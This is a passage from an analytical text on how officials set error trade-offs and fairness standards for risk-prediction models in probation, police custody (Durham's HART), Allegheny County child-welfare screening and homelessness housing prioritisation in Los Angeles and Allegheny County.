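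Officials' preferred ratio may not be stable. Philadelphia's leaders started with a ratio of ten, accepted far less, and then raised the figure with each version. In Durham, officers made their own forecasts for 888 custody events without seeing HART's. The officers classed 6% of the events as high risk, compared with HART's 15%, and agreed with only about one in ten of its high-risk forecasts. They may have thought the suspects less dangerous, or been less willing than the force's leaders to raise a false alarm.

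Barnes and Hyatt expect the first ratio to change, because leaders can't know what 10 to 1 means until they see how many people it flags. They recommend that leaders look at the errors from each trial model and adjust the ratio. A rough ratio may be enough, because ratios from 7 to 1 up to 12 to 1 gave murder forecasts similar enough that Philadelphia's officials raised no objections.

Leaving the ratio out still involves a judgement. *Using Regression Kernels to Forecast A Failure to Appear in Court* (2014) points out that standard software gives both errors equal weight unless someone changes the setting. That study gave false alarms twice the weight of misses, partly because it might be illegal to monitor defendants whom no court had yet convicted.

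This is a good reason to ask officials how they weigh false alarms against misses, but their first answer may still be unreliable. Data scientists could show them several possible lists, with the number of false alarms and misses each would produce, and ask which they would choose if they had enough staff. The agency could then record that choice separately from the list its current staff can handle.

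The answer also depends on whom the data scientists ask. Philadelphia's leaders saw a false positive mainly as wasted staff time, but extra appointments also give the person supervised more chances to miss one, which can lead to jail. In the University of Cambridge's *Helping police make custody decisions using artificial intelligence*, the criminologist Lawrence Sherman said that for every suspect on bail who kills someone, police hold tens of thousands of non-violent suspects longer than necessary. Oswald and colleagues propose that police forces should have to justify both a cautious approach to false negatives and the percentage of each kind of error.

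### One ratio, two groups

A single cost ratio for everyone doesn't determine how errors are distributed between groups. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) gives an example with 1,000 women on parole, half of whom succeed, and 1,500 men, a third of whom succeed. In both groups, the model misclassifies 40% of those who succeed and 40% of those who fail.

For women, this means 200 wrong predictions of success and 200 wrong predictions of failure. For men, the numbers are 400 and 200. The error rates are equal, but the ratio between the two kinds of error is 1 to 1 for women and 2 to 1 for men. If the data scientists adjust the men's predictions to 200 errors of each kind, the ratios match. But the model then wrongly predicts success for 20% of the men who fail, compared with 40% of the women who fail.

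One reply is to make the ratio the fairness standard. *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Conformal Prediction Sets* (2020) lists "cost ratio parity", under which the two errors have the same relative weight for each group. This is easy to defend, since a robbery harms its victim equally whoever commits it. Under Seed's rule, this standard means one score threshold for everyone, which also avoids the legal risk of separate thresholds by race. But groups with different base rates will usually have different recall and false positive rates, and officials have to decide whether to accept that.

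They can't decide without seeing the figures. Barnes and Hyatt report Model C's errors by risk class in detail, but not by race.

### After the models

Durham stopped using HART in 2021, after assessing about 12,200 people. The force blamed "the resources required to constantly refine and refresh the model" to meet ethical and legal requirements. A later study put HART's overall accuracy at 53.8%, which Fair Trials compared to flipping a coin. Because HART used three classes, a better comparison is classing everyone as moderate risk, which would have been right 48% of the time in 2013. Thompson (2022), in *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*, reported that HART did slightly better than custody officers in a two-year pilot.

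Durham doesn't appear to have introduced a similar model since. According to *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts*, all police forces in England and Wales now use the Active Risk Management System, and the probation service uses the Offender Assessment System. Neither tool is a direct successor to HART. Philadelphia's probation department was still using Model C in 2012, and there appears to be no public account of what it uses now.

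*Nested Conformal Prediction Sets for Classification with Applications to Probation Data* (2021) develops the method further. It still starts from cost ratios, such as 5 to 1 for predicting no arrest when the person is later arrested for a violent crime. But where the evidence is unclear, its conformal method can give a set of possible outcomes, such as "no arrest or a non-violent arrest". It builds these sets so that they contain the true outcome at a rate fixed in advance. An officer who receives a set with two outcomes still has to choose the kind of supervision.

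## Child-welfare screening in Allegheny County

Philadelphia's leaders could state their view of errors as a single ratio. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, similar judgements went into many smaller decisions about a child-welfare model, such as which child's score staff would see and what they should do if it was high. Hotline staff have used the model, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, since August 2016 to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. According to the county Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, it was the first tool of its kind in child welfare and was still in use in October 2026.

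### From a phone call to a score

State law requires the county to investigate every report that alleges abuse. About four in five reports mainly allege neglect. A call screener recommends whether to investigate these, and a supervisor decides. Rittenhouse and colleagues write that before 2016, screeners could look up a family's history in the county's linked databases but had little guidance on how to use it, and the county couldn't tell whether they had looked. Screeners almost never learned what happened to a child afterwards, so they had little chance to improve.

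The tool is trained to predict whether a court will order a child removed from home within two years of the report, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024). The county's website describes the score more loosely, as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm". A removal order depends on what an investigator found and how a judge weighed it, and many children suffer harm that never comes before a court.

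The tool produces a score in four steps:

1. For each child in the household, it estimates the chance of removal if the county investigates. It uses records on everyone named in the report, including earlier reports, court cases, time in jail and contact with other county services. Race is not a predictor.
2. It converts this chance to a score from 1 to 20. Each score covers about 5% of the children in a set of past reports.
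3. It takes the highest score among the children in the household.
4. It shows the screener either that number or a label.

The label depends on the children's ages as well as the score. If the highest score is 18 or more and at least one child is under 16, the screener sees "High Risk Protocol" instead of a number. The default is then to investigate, and a supervisor has to approve any exception. In November 2018 the county added a low-risk label, which recommends not investigating. It originally covered families whose highest score was below 10 and whose children were all over 11. In October 2019 the county extended it to families with scores up to 12 and no child under 7.

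Allegheny County applies the same cut-offs to every race, unlike Oregon's corrected model. Neither the county nor Oregon's hotline has a fixed number of places to fill.

### Who decided what

County leaders started the project in 2014 by inviting bids. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2017), they chose a team that was led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology and included Emily Putnam-Hornstein of the University of Southern California. They later hired other organisations to evaluate the tool.

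| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Seek a predictive tool, hire the designers, and commission an ethical review and evaluations | County |
| Restrict the score to trained staff and treat it as advice | County |
| Change which families get a home visit before the screening decision | County |
| Set the rule for keeping or dropping predictors | Designers |
| Convert probabilities to a scale from 1 to 20 | Designers, after much debate |
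| Score families when someone calls, instead of scoring every child at birth | Apparently both |
| Set the rules for high and low scores | Both |

It is harder to tell who chose the label and the exclusion of race, because the designers built both into the model and the county adopted it. The county already required staff to assess every child in a household, so it was natural to score them all, but this policy didn't determine whether screeners should see each child's score or only the highest.

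The county and its designers met with community members and other stakeholders, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool evaluation*. In its own account, the county lists community engagement among the steps it took but doesn't mention any resulting changes.

For the first few months, the tool gave a score only if at least one child in the report was already in the county's records. Newborns usually weren't, even when their parents had long histories with the county, so staff got no score for some of the children most at risk. From December 2016, the tool gave a score if anyone in the report was in the records.

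Officials can receive relevant evidence on fairness and still decide against what it suggests, as the county did with home visits. The county had required staff to visit before deciding on any report that involved a child under 7. The designers found that when a visit was compulsory, screeners were more inclined to screen out Black children, while for older children they were more inclined to investigate Black children than white ones. The county nevertheless lowered the age limit to under 4. It also made visits compulsory for some other families, such as those with four or more uninvestigated reports in two years. Its published response mentions the finding and the new age limit together but doesn't explain why the county lowered the limit.

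### The ethical review

Before the launch, the county asked two ethicists, Tim Dare of the University of Auckland and Eileen Gambrill of Berkeley, to review the plan. The county calls them independent, although one of the designers also worked at the University of Auckland.

Dare and Gambrill's main argument was that screeners already make mistakes in these decisions, so the relevant question is whether they would make fewer with the tool. They thought it mattered that the tool would score a family only after someone had called, because the call gives the county a reason to look. They also assumed the tool would use only records a diligent screener could already consult. They concluded that there were "significant ethical issues" in not using the tool if it was more accurate than the alternatives.

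Black children were almost three times as likely as white children to have contact with the county's child-welfare system, and the designers' work suggested that poverty didn't fully explain this. Dare and Gambrill compared the racial disparities in the data to the feedback loop in policing, where a model trained on biased stops and arrests sends officers back to the same people. They thought the screening tool was different because a high score leads to an inquiry that can correct errors, followed by help if the family needs it.

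I don't think this fully answers the objection. An investigation may correct a mistaken score, but it still burdens the family and can end with a court taking the children away. Under the decision tree from Chicago, the tool is assistive for a neglected child and may be punitive for a parent who was wrongly reported, so the two would care about different errors.

 

The argument from accuracy also depends on the outcome the model is trained to predict. If courts and caseworkers removed Black children from their homes too readily in the past, a model could predict removals very accurately while repeating that bias.

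The review's approval came with conditions, including staff training, continued monitoring, effective services and enough money to provide them. The county agreed to most of these, gave staff three hours of training and commissioned outside evaluations. Dare and Gambrill had also asked for rules on using information about relatives who were not the main focus of a call. The county replied that consent and privacy weren't relevant because its staff could already see the data.

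### Checking the errors by race

Chouldechova and colleagues (2018), including Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein, published a case study comparing the tool's performance by race. They based their case for its fairness partly on a measure called AUC. Across all pairs of one child whom a court later removed from home and one who stayed, AUC is the share in which the model gave the removed child the higher score. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The researchers also examined false positive rates.

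These comparisons can show whether the model ranks one group's children less accurately. The county still has to decide whether an unnecessary investigation is worse than a missed child, which errors should be equal across races, and how high a score must be before investigation becomes the default. AUC doesn't depend on the cut-off, so moving the high-risk rule from 18 to 15 would leave it unchanged.

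The ACLU's 2023 audit, *The Devil is in the Details*, reports that the case study also called the choice of a 20-point scale "not a principled decision". The scale ranks children without making their actual risk clear. Fewer than half of the children who scored 20 were later removed, although that score sounds close to certainty.

### The 2023 audit

The American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group did the audit using county data. They had records of reports from 2010 to 2014 with about 800 variables, the weights of several versions of the model, and three months of scores from early 2021. Most of their results are for the version in use in July 2021, which the county has since replaced.

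They argue mainly that technical choices acted as policy. The designers had to decide how strongly a variable must be related to removal before the model could use it, and they called their threshold "rather arbitrary" in a footnote to their 2017 report. That threshold could determine whether a parent's mental health record counted against the family. No elected official voted on it, and parents had no chance to object.

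#### Whose score staff see

The auditors compared several ways of showing staff the same predictions: each child's score, the alleged victim's score, the household's highest score, or a label based on that highest score. In their example, a family has children aged 5, 10 and 15, whose scores are 5, 10 and 18, and someone reports that the 5-year-old is being neglected. The 5-year-old's score is low, but under the county's rule the whole family is high-risk because of the 15-year-old's score.

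Using the highest score among a family's children tends to give larger families higher scores. About 15% of individual children score from 18 to 20. If siblings' scores were unrelated, 39% of families with three children would have at least one child in that range. The real figure is lower because siblings share much of their history, but larger families are still more likely to have a child in that range.

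When the auditors scored children individually, most scores were about equally common among Black and non-Black families. Under the county's household rule, 33% of Black households counted as high-risk, compared with 20% of others. Family size didn't explain the difference, since Black households had higher average scores than other households of the same size. The auditors counted a household as Black if the county's data recorded anyone in the report as Black.

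The designers had mostly tested the model on individual children. When the auditors tested it on whole households, which is how staff use it, it sometimes had a lower AUC, more false positives and larger racial gaps. They also checked whether the model ranked a removed child of one race above a child of the other race who had stayed at home. The model did significantly worse for Black people on this measure.

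#### Which records count

The auditors then retrained the model without some of its data. Leaving out juvenile probation records lowered the AUC from 0.739 to 0.737. So did leaving out the variables that record whether a person had *ever* been in jail, on juvenile probation or eligible for certain public benefits. These variables are much more common in Black households:

| Someone in the household has ever been | Black households | Other households |
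|---|---|---|
| On juvenile probation | 27% | 9% |
| In the county jail | 65% | 40% |
| Eligible for public benefits | 97% | 80% |

A parent can't change such a record. The benefits data are also one-sided, because they leave out families who pay for private care.

The same applies to disability. This version of the model had three variables on behavioural health, a category that covers mental health and addiction services. The auditors compared people whose data were identical except for whether the alleged perpetrator had a behavioural health record. Those with the record scored up to three points higher, enough to move a family from 15 to the high-risk cut-off of 18. Leaving these variables out hardly changed the AUC either.

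#### How strong is the argument?

If two models predict equally well but flag different families, the choice between them has to rest on something other than accuracy, and in a public agency that is a matter of policy. I find this argument convincing, and it applies well beyond Allegheny County. But it doesn't show that the auditors' alternatives were better. AUC measures how well a model ranks cases across the whole range of scores, so two models with almost the same AUC could still differ in how many endangered children they place above the cut-off.

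Removing the "ever" variables also did little to improve racial equity. In reports involving five or more people, the original model would have recommended investigating 47.4% of Black households and 30% of others, a gap of 17.4 percentage points. Without those variables, the gap was 15.6 points. Changing who sees which score seems to matter much more than changing the data.

The county was also more open than most agencies. The auditors could quote the "rather arbitrary" footnote because it appeared in a public report, and they could retrain the model because the county had given them the data.

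The auditors asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 and had received none by the time they published. The county appears not to have replied publicly to their specific findings since then. The closest it has come is its Department of Human Services' *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*, a review that contrasts the perceived effects of such tools with their measured effects. This is a reasonable way to defend having a tool, but the studies of Allegheny's tool compare screening with it to screening without it, so they don't show whether a version with individual scores, or without probation records, would have been fairer.

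### What happened after the launch

The county hired Stanford researchers to evaluate the tool. In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) compared about 31,000 children in reports made before the launch with about 34,000 in reports made after it. They measured the share of investigations that led to further action or were followed by another report within 60 days, which is similar to precision. This share rose after the launch, although part of the gain faded. Among children whom staff did not investigate, the share with another report within 60 days may have risen slightly.

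The improvement was larger or lasted longer for white children and faded faster for Black children. Investigation rates had been falling before the launch, and the tool and its accompanying policies stopped the decline, especially for Black children. Screeners' decisions did not become significantly more consistent with one another, but with only 11 screeners, the study could easily have missed a change.

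Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation on Allegheny Family Screening Tool Released* (2019) announced better accuracy and smaller racial disparities in how often the county opened a case after investigating. Those disparities can shrink because the county opens cases for more white families, even if no Black family is better off.

Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023) evaluated the tool again in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, this time studying the version introduced in 2019. The investigation rate rose by about two percentage points, mostly among families labeled high-risk. The share of investigations that led to services fell by eight points, although it also fell for abuse reports, where staff don't use the score. The rate of removals within 180 days of an investigation fell by 2.7 points for neglect reports and 1.5 points for abuse reports, so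 the tool might account for the difference of about one point.

Racial differences generally narrowed, but some widened. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince warn that they could not fully separate the tool's effects from those of other policy changes or the pandemic. The county's summary, *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2023), was more optimistic, reporting "suggestive evidence" that the racial gap in removals had disappeared.

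### Did the racial gap shrink?

The most detailed study of race is by Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, in a version published in 2026. Two of the three disclose that they built the tool and still work with the county. The three researchers used 79,725 neglect reports from 2010 to 2019 to compare how investigation rates for Black and white children changed after the tool's launch.

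Before the county adopted the tool, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child. The gap then shrank by 3.3 points across all reports, falling sharply in the first year and then partly returning. Among reports with scores of 18 or more, which are investigated by default, it shrank by 6 points, or 65%, and that reduction seems to have lasted. Since the effect was concentrated in these reports, the default probably mattered more than the information in the score.

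For removals, the authors could use abuse reports as a control group, because staff must investigate them with or without the tool. Changes in the racial gap among these reports therefore reflect other causes. After subtracting those changes, they estimated that the tool reduced the gap in removals within three months by 1.7 points, or about half. The estimate is uncertain and narrowly misses the usual 5% standard for statistical significance.

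The paper says that, as far as its authors knew, no other relevant changes to screening coincided with the launch. But Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince list several, including the new rules on home visits. If the designers' earlier finding was right, fewer compulsory visits would probably have widened the racial gap, so that reduction may have hidden some of the tool's effect. The effect of the visits that the county added is harder to guess.

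They also counted errors, treating removal within six months as the sign that a child had needed an investigation. They call the results false positive and false negative rates, but the denominator is all neglect reports in each group, which makes the first a false positive share:

| Share of all neglect reports | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
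| Investigated, no removal within six months | 37.0% | 35.6% | 42.8% | 41.2% |
| Investigated, no allegation upheld | 21.7% | 17.8% | 24.8% | 20.2% |
| Not investigated, removal within six months | 1.50% | 1.17% | 3.02% | 2.70% |

Every figure improved for both groups, but the racial gaps in the first and third rows barely changed. Investigations without a removal were 5.8 points more common for Black children before the tool and 5.6 points more common after it. Missed children were twice as common among reports involving Black children before the tool and 2.3 times as common afterwards, because the figure for white children fell faster.

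Some of this gap reflects higher removal rates among Black children, which a comparison of recall would account for. Still, an official who cared about equal investigation rates would conclude that the tool had made screening fairer, while one who cared about missed children might see no progress in closing the gap. The study could have shown whether the tool met its goal only if the county had chosen between these measures beforehand.

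The auditors cite a study by Cheng and colleagues, who found that the racial gap in investigations was smaller than it would have been if screeners had always followed the tool. This is compatible with the result from Rittenhouse and colleagues, because staff with the tool can have a smaller gap than either staff without it or the tool by itself.

### When caseworkers disregard the score

All of this assumes that staff respond to the score. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied what caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado, said to each other when they used a similar tool. The county had developed the tool with Vaithianathan's centre in Auckland, and it also predicted removal within two years and gave scores from 1 to 20.

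Eiermann and colleagues transcribed 41 meetings at which teams discussed 207 reports. The county had randomly assigned some of the teams to see the score. These teams were supposed to look at it after an initial discussion and then make a final decision. The researchers found only two decisions that changed because of a high score. Across the reports, the score was not significantly related to whether the team chose to investigate.

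Caseworkers welcomed a score when it matched their judgment and explained it away when it didn't. They thought the tool gave too much weight to a family's past. They also thought, correctly, that it couldn't take account of the current allegation, because the score used only historical records. They ignored scores in the middle of the range, and one caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number". The screen also showed the share of children removed from home at each score, which was 35% for a score of 20, but nobody discussed it.

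The study covers one county soon after it began using the tool, and the caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them. The county has since updated the tool. In the larger trial that included these recordings, teams with access to the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports, so the score had some influence.

Scores appear to have mattered more in Northampton County. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) describes a randomised trial there with 4,752 referrals. When supervisors saw a score alongside the usual records, foster-care placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell. The researchers found no evidence that racial disparities widened.

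Equalising a score's errors between groups changes nothing for families if caseworkers disregard the score. Allegheny County reduced this problem by making investigation the default for scores above a cut-off. That makes the cut-off one of the county's most important policy choices, and officials could raise it from 18 to 19 without changing the model.

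## Choosing who gets housing first in Los Angeles and Allegheny County

In 2020, Allegheny County's Department of Human Services began using a risk score to decide which homeless people to offer housing first. It designed the score with the same Auckland research centre as its child-welfare tool. Los Angeles County faced the same decision but asked people who had been homeless to help revise a questionnaire.

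Both counties have far more homeless people than places to offer them. *LA thinks AI could help decide which homeless people get scarce housing* (Stern, 2024) reported that at least 75,000 people were homeless in Los Angeles County. The county needed about four more places in permanent supportive housing, which combines a subsidised home with services such as mental health care, for every one available. Since 2012 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has required areas that receive its homelessness funding to assess people in a standard way and give priority to the most vulnerable.

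Both counties used the VI-SPDAT, a questionnaire that the consulting firm OrgCode and the non-profit Community Solutions released in 2013. Staff ask roughly three dozen questions on housing, health, drug use, arrests and abuse, then add up the points. The developers suggested considering people with 8 points or more for supportive housing and people with 4 to 7 for temporary rent support.

Black people tended to get lower scores. *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (Cheng, Drayton and colleagues, 2024) reports that the averages in Allegheny County were 7.5 for Black clients and 8.4 for white clients. A lower average doesn't prove bias, since one group could be in less danger than the other. Los Angeles provides stronger evidence of bias, because researchers there looked up what happened to people after they answered the questions. Among those who later had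 a crisis, such as a jail stay or a psychiatric emergency, Black people had received lower scores than white people.

One reason may be that people don't tell a stranger everything, especially if they have learned to distrust the authorities. Debra Gatlin, who helps clients of the Los Angeles mental health department find housing, told Stern about a man who had previously scored 6. After she assured the man that his answers wouldn't get him into trouble, he scored 16. In December 2020, OrgCode told communities to phase out the questionnaire.

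### An advisory board without the final say

In 2018 a Los Angeles committee on homelessness among Black people called for research on the questionnaire. The Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority (LAHSA), which then ran the region's system, set the goals with a group of funders and a policy institute. A team led by the University of Southern California did the research from March 2020 to May 2023. Its final report is *Coordinated Entry System Triage Tool Research and Refinement* (CESTTRR).

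The researchers recruited a community advisory board of 20 people from 47 applicants. Nearly three-quarters of the members had been homeless, more than half provided homelessness services, and about a third were Black. A member and a researcher co-chaired the board.

A separate planning group of about 15 people included representatives of LAHSA, the county's health and mental health departments, and funders. It met about four times a year and had more control over the agenda. For example, it steered the project towards the questionnaire for single adults and asked the researchers to study a possible cut-off score. The board could only advise, and LAHSA would decide whether to use the new tool.

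Federal rules had largely determined who would get help first. Reba Stevens, a board member who had been homeless for 21 years, wanted to help people soon after they lost their homes, when a little support might be enough. She objected that under the existing approach people had to be "broke down and shattered" before they got help.

Eric Rice, the social work professor who led the project, agreed that people who had to wait would get worse, but compared them to patients with sprained ankles in an emergency room where others have arterial bleeds. According to Stern, the other members sympathised with Stevens but concluded that HUD's rule required them to put the people in greatest need first. HUD could not confirm whether an area that did otherwise would lose funding.

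### What the new score predicts

The researchers proposed five ways of measuring need from existing records, including long-term homelessness and death. Each had problems. The death records, for example, were incomplete, and the people in them were much more likely to be white than the people using the homelessness system. After discussions with the board and the planning group, the project chose a broad label. A person counted as vulnerable if at least one of these things happened within two years:

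- an emergency or inpatient visit at a county health facility
- a crisis stay at a county mental health facility
- a jail booking or probation
- a diagnosis of a substance use disorder at a county facility
- a death recorded by the medical examiner.

This label, like the City Attorney's, depends partly on whom the police arrest. It can also miss people who are ill but never visit a county clinic.

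The researchers had 71,747 completed questionnaires from 2015 to 2018. They trained a simple model on two-thirds of them and tested it on the rest. Some people had received housing, which might have prevented a crisis, so the researchers estimated what would have happened to them without it. The results were nearly the same under three assumptions about how much housing had helped.

The first version of the model used only nine of the 35 questions. Community members thought this left out too much, so the researchers looked for other questions with some predictive value and ended up with 19. The extra questions hardly affected accuracy. The questions the project cut included ones about exchanging sex for money, past head injuries, and whether people had activities that made them feel happy and fulfilled. Staff now ask whether someone has been to an emergency room in the past six months rather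 than how many times.

The board reworded most of the remaining questions, voted on alternatives and tried them out in role plays. It also helped change how staff ask the questions. Staff should wait until they know the client, find a private place, and offer an interviewer who shares the client's race, gender or sexual orientation. They should offer breaks after difficult questions and explain that answering "yes" to questions about drugs won't lead to punishment.

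The researchers' model gave 14 points to anyone the police had detained for more than 24 hours in the past six months, while no other question was worth more than three. The researchers lowered that one score to five because such an extreme value would have been hard to justify to the people using the tool. Detention still counts for more than a hospital stay, a call to a crisis service and a threat of self-harm combined.

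### How the racial gap closed

The researchers chose the fairness measure themselves. They focused on false negatives, the main concern in an assistive programme. Because they were comparing scores across the whole range instead of at one threshold, they used a "generalised" false negative rate. They calculated it for each group by averaging the chances of *no* crisis that the model had given to people who later had one. If the model had given three such people a 50%, 40% and 30% chance of a crisis, their chances of no crisis would be 50%, 60% and 70%, and the rate would be 60%.

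They also set the targets, which were gaps of less than one percentage point between groups and an AUC above 0.60 (0.5 is no better than guessing). They showed the board and the planning group the trade-offs and asked for comments before finishing the tool.

To meet the targets, the researchers changed some of the outcomes in the training data. They took the lowest-risk people in the favoured group who had had a crisis and recorded them as not having had one. They did the reverse for the highest-risk people in the disadvantaged group who had not had a crisis. Then they retrained the model with different numbers of these changes. The finished questionnaire gives everyone the same points for the same answers, so staff don't need a separate threshold for each race.

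The table shows the results for the old questionnaire, for a version that aimed only at accuracy, and for the final version:

| | Old questionnaire | Accuracy only | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Generalised false negative rate, white | 54.1% | 55.4% | 60.6% |
| Generalised false negative rate, Black | 60.0% | 57.6% | 61.3% |
| Generalised false negative rate, Latino | 57.3% | 55.1% | 60.8% |

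The gap between Black and white people fell from 5.9 percentage points to 0.7, but mainly because the rate for white people rose. The rate for Black people also rose slightly, and was higher than in the accuracy-only version.

This doesn't necessarily mean that the final version is worse for Black people. The rate depends on the overall level of the model's probabilities, while a person's place in the queue depends on how their score compares with other people's. Equal rates are also weak evidence of a good score, because a model that gave everyone the same probability would have no gap at all. The final version ranks people better than the old questionnaire did. Among the 10% of people with the highest scores, 57% later had a crisis, compared with 49% under the questionnaire.

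CESTTRR suggests a priority flag for supportive housing at 17 points, which about 5% of people in the old data would have reached, while more than 60% had scored at least 8 on the old questionnaire. Gaps in false negatives between groups were smallest at 17 points and grew at lower thresholds, so the score could become less fair if staff had to go further down the list.

Fairer scores may not lead to more housing for Black people. Black people made up 45% of those who scored 17 points or more, but 51% of those who moved into supportive housing between 2016 and 2018, because staff considered more than the score. If the new score influenced decisions more than the old one did, the share of housing that goes to Black people could fall.

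All these error rates come from answers to the old questions. The researchers tested the new questionnaire with 49 clients, and 98% were comfortable with the process. Of those who remembered the old questionnaire, 55% preferred the new one. But the researchers didn't keep the answers, so they couldn't tell whether the new wording made scores more accurate or narrowed the racial gap.

### From the final report to daily use

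Los Angeles changed how it used the old score before it replaced the questionnaire. Its *CES Permanent Supportive Housing Prioritization and Matching Guidance* (2023) cited the project's findings on bias and made the score one factor among several. Adults still needed 8 points, unless staff identified them by discussing their case. They also needed identity documents and proof of a social security number. Among people who met these conditions, staff could give priority to those who had been homeless or enrolled in a programme the longest. Even with a fair score, therefore, someone without documents could wait longer than someone less vulnerable.

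LAHSA planned to start using the new questionnaire by January 2025. The county has since created its own homelessness department, which took over from LAHSA (LAist, *LA County launches new homelessness department*). In April 2026 the department was training staff to use the 19-question tool, now called the Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool. It has replaced the VI-SPDAT for adults (Los Angeles County HSH, *Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool (LA HAT) Training*, 2026).

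The training notice also says the tool can help connect people to "the right type of housing". The researchers had warned against this use because they designed the score to show who is most at risk. Someone at high risk might do well with temporary rent support, while someone at lower risk might need supportive housing.

There appears to be no public record of whether the county adopted the 17-point flag, or of scores and placements by race since the change. The researchers had recommended checking these regularly.

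### Allegheny County's score from records

Allegheny County had its own reasons to replace the VI-SPDAT. In 2018 its analysts found that the scores didn't significantly predict who would return to homeless services. In focus groups, former clients worried about the interview, which took 45 minutes and could bring back past trauma.

The replacement, the Allegheny Housing Assessment, usually needs no such interview. Since August 2020 it has used county records on jail, courts, child welfare, health care and homeless services to predict whether, in the next 12 months, a person will have a jail stay, a hospital stay for mental health or addiction, or four or more emergency-room visits. The last two count only if Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, paid for them. Three models, none of which uses race as a predictor, each give a score from 1 to 20, and the county combines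 these into one score from 1 to 10.

Some people have few records, perhaps because they have just moved to the county or avoided services while fleeing violence. For them, staff use a short back-up questionnaire of the VI-SPDAT questions that best predict the same outcomes. The person's place in the queue then depends on the higher of the two scores.

Cheng and colleagues studied 6,542 assessments of single Black and white adults between January 2018 and March 2022, about two-thirds of them from before the change. They counted a person as "served" if a housing provider enrolled them, although not everyone who enrolled moved into a home.

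| | Black clients | White clients |
|---|---|---|
| Served, before the change | 14.5% | 17.6% |
| Served, after the change | 19.5% | 23.3% |
| Average new score, after the change | 7.1 | 6.6 |
| Assessed with the back-up questionnaire | 11.8% | 24.5% |
| Served after a back-up assessment | 15.4% | 30.0% |

Black clients' scores were no longer lower than white clients', and providers served more people in both groups. But the gap in service between the two groups remained, at 3.8 percentage points compared with 3.1 before.

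Much of the remaining gap came from the back-up questionnaire. Among people whom staff ranked using records alone, providers served roughly 21% of white clients and 20% of Black clients, judging from the figures. White clients were twice as likely as Black clients to need the questionnaire, because the county had less data on them, and among clients who needed it, white clients were also twice as likely to be served.

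Using the higher of a client's two scores can only help that client, but housing places are limited, so raising some clients' scores moves others down the queue. Here the rule raised white clients' scores more often.

Part of the difference may be because White clients were more likely to have been homeless for a long time or to have a disability, both of which can qualify people for housing. After Cheng and colleagues accounted for such differences, the racial gap among people assessed with the back-up was no longer statistically significant. But they had only 399 of these assessments, so they couldn't rule out a large gap.

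Staff generally followed the new scores. The researchers retrospectively calculated people's scores on the new scale for the period before the change, and found no clear relationship with who was served. After the change, each extra point was associated with about 35% higher odds of being served. Strict eligibility rules limited how far staff could change someone's place in the queue, and staff had less discretion than the county's child-welfare screeners.

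Staff could depart from the score by using the back-up questionnaire, which they did in 18% of assessments. County rules required it in many of these cases. Staff sometimes chose to use it in others, but then they had to record why. Their most common reasons included gaps in the data and clients who hadn't lived in the county consistently.

The county changed its housing programmes during the pandemic in 2020, which makes it harder to isolate the new tool's effect. One of the study's authors also led the tool's development. Before the launch, the consultancy Eticas had found that the models worked consistently across racial groups. Even if that finding was correct, service could still be unequal, because the finding didn't cover people for whom the county would need a different assessment.

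### What people who had been homeless changed

The two counties defined need similarly. Both count jail, emergency care and mental health crises, although Los Angeles also includes deaths and counts even a single emergency visit. Cheng and colleagues describe no role for former clients in choosing Allegheny's outcomes. In Los Angeles, board members helped choose the outcomes, but from a list that the researchers had drawn up using the available records. HUD's rule had excluded the most different proposal, helping people before they reached a crisis.

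The board had more influence on how the county learns about a person's needs. Its members understood why someone might hide a jail stay or an addiction, and they changed the questions and the interview to make it easier to answer honestly. Allegheny County mostly avoided the problem by looking people up in its records. This spares people a distressing interview but gives them less control over what the county considers.

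The Los Angeles approach is probably less accurate than it could be. A model that the researchers trained on about 100 pieces of information from the questionnaire and county records had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.60 for the final questionnaire. A score based on records might find many more of the people at highest risk. Case managers in the pilot believed the board's changes led people to answer more honestly. If so, the changes may have narrowed the gap, but there appears to be no public test of this.

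### The objection that a better ranking adds no housing

Stevens served on an advisory board but remained unconvinced that the county needed a better score. She thought homelessness had "gotten too far out of hand" for any tool to be the right one, and that it made no sense to call housing a human right and then require people to score high to get it. Amsterdam's Participation Council, which represents welfare clients, also objected to its city's model as a whole.

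If four more places are needed for every one available, even a perfect ranking leaves most people waiting. The shortage may also get worse. Los Angeles County (2025) projected that it would have $562 million for homelessness programmes in 2026–27 but would need $865 million to keep its existing ones. LAist (2026) reported that the number of people living outdoors in the city had risen by 7.9% in a year.

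Rice accepts that the project made an inadequate system fairer without fixing the housing shortage. He argues that the county will keep choosing people for the places it has, so it should choose fairly until the country builds more housing. This is a good reason to correct a biased score, but not to spend money on ever more refined scores if the same money could pay for homes.

Changing how housing is allocated might also help more people with the same number of places. The Los Angeles researchers designed an algorithm that matches people to types of housing according to how much each type is likely to help them. In simulations, it raised the share of people who stayed out of homelessness for two years by at least 1.9 percentage points. This approach is closer to Stevens's aim than ranking people by risk is, because it can favour someone who needs only a little help.

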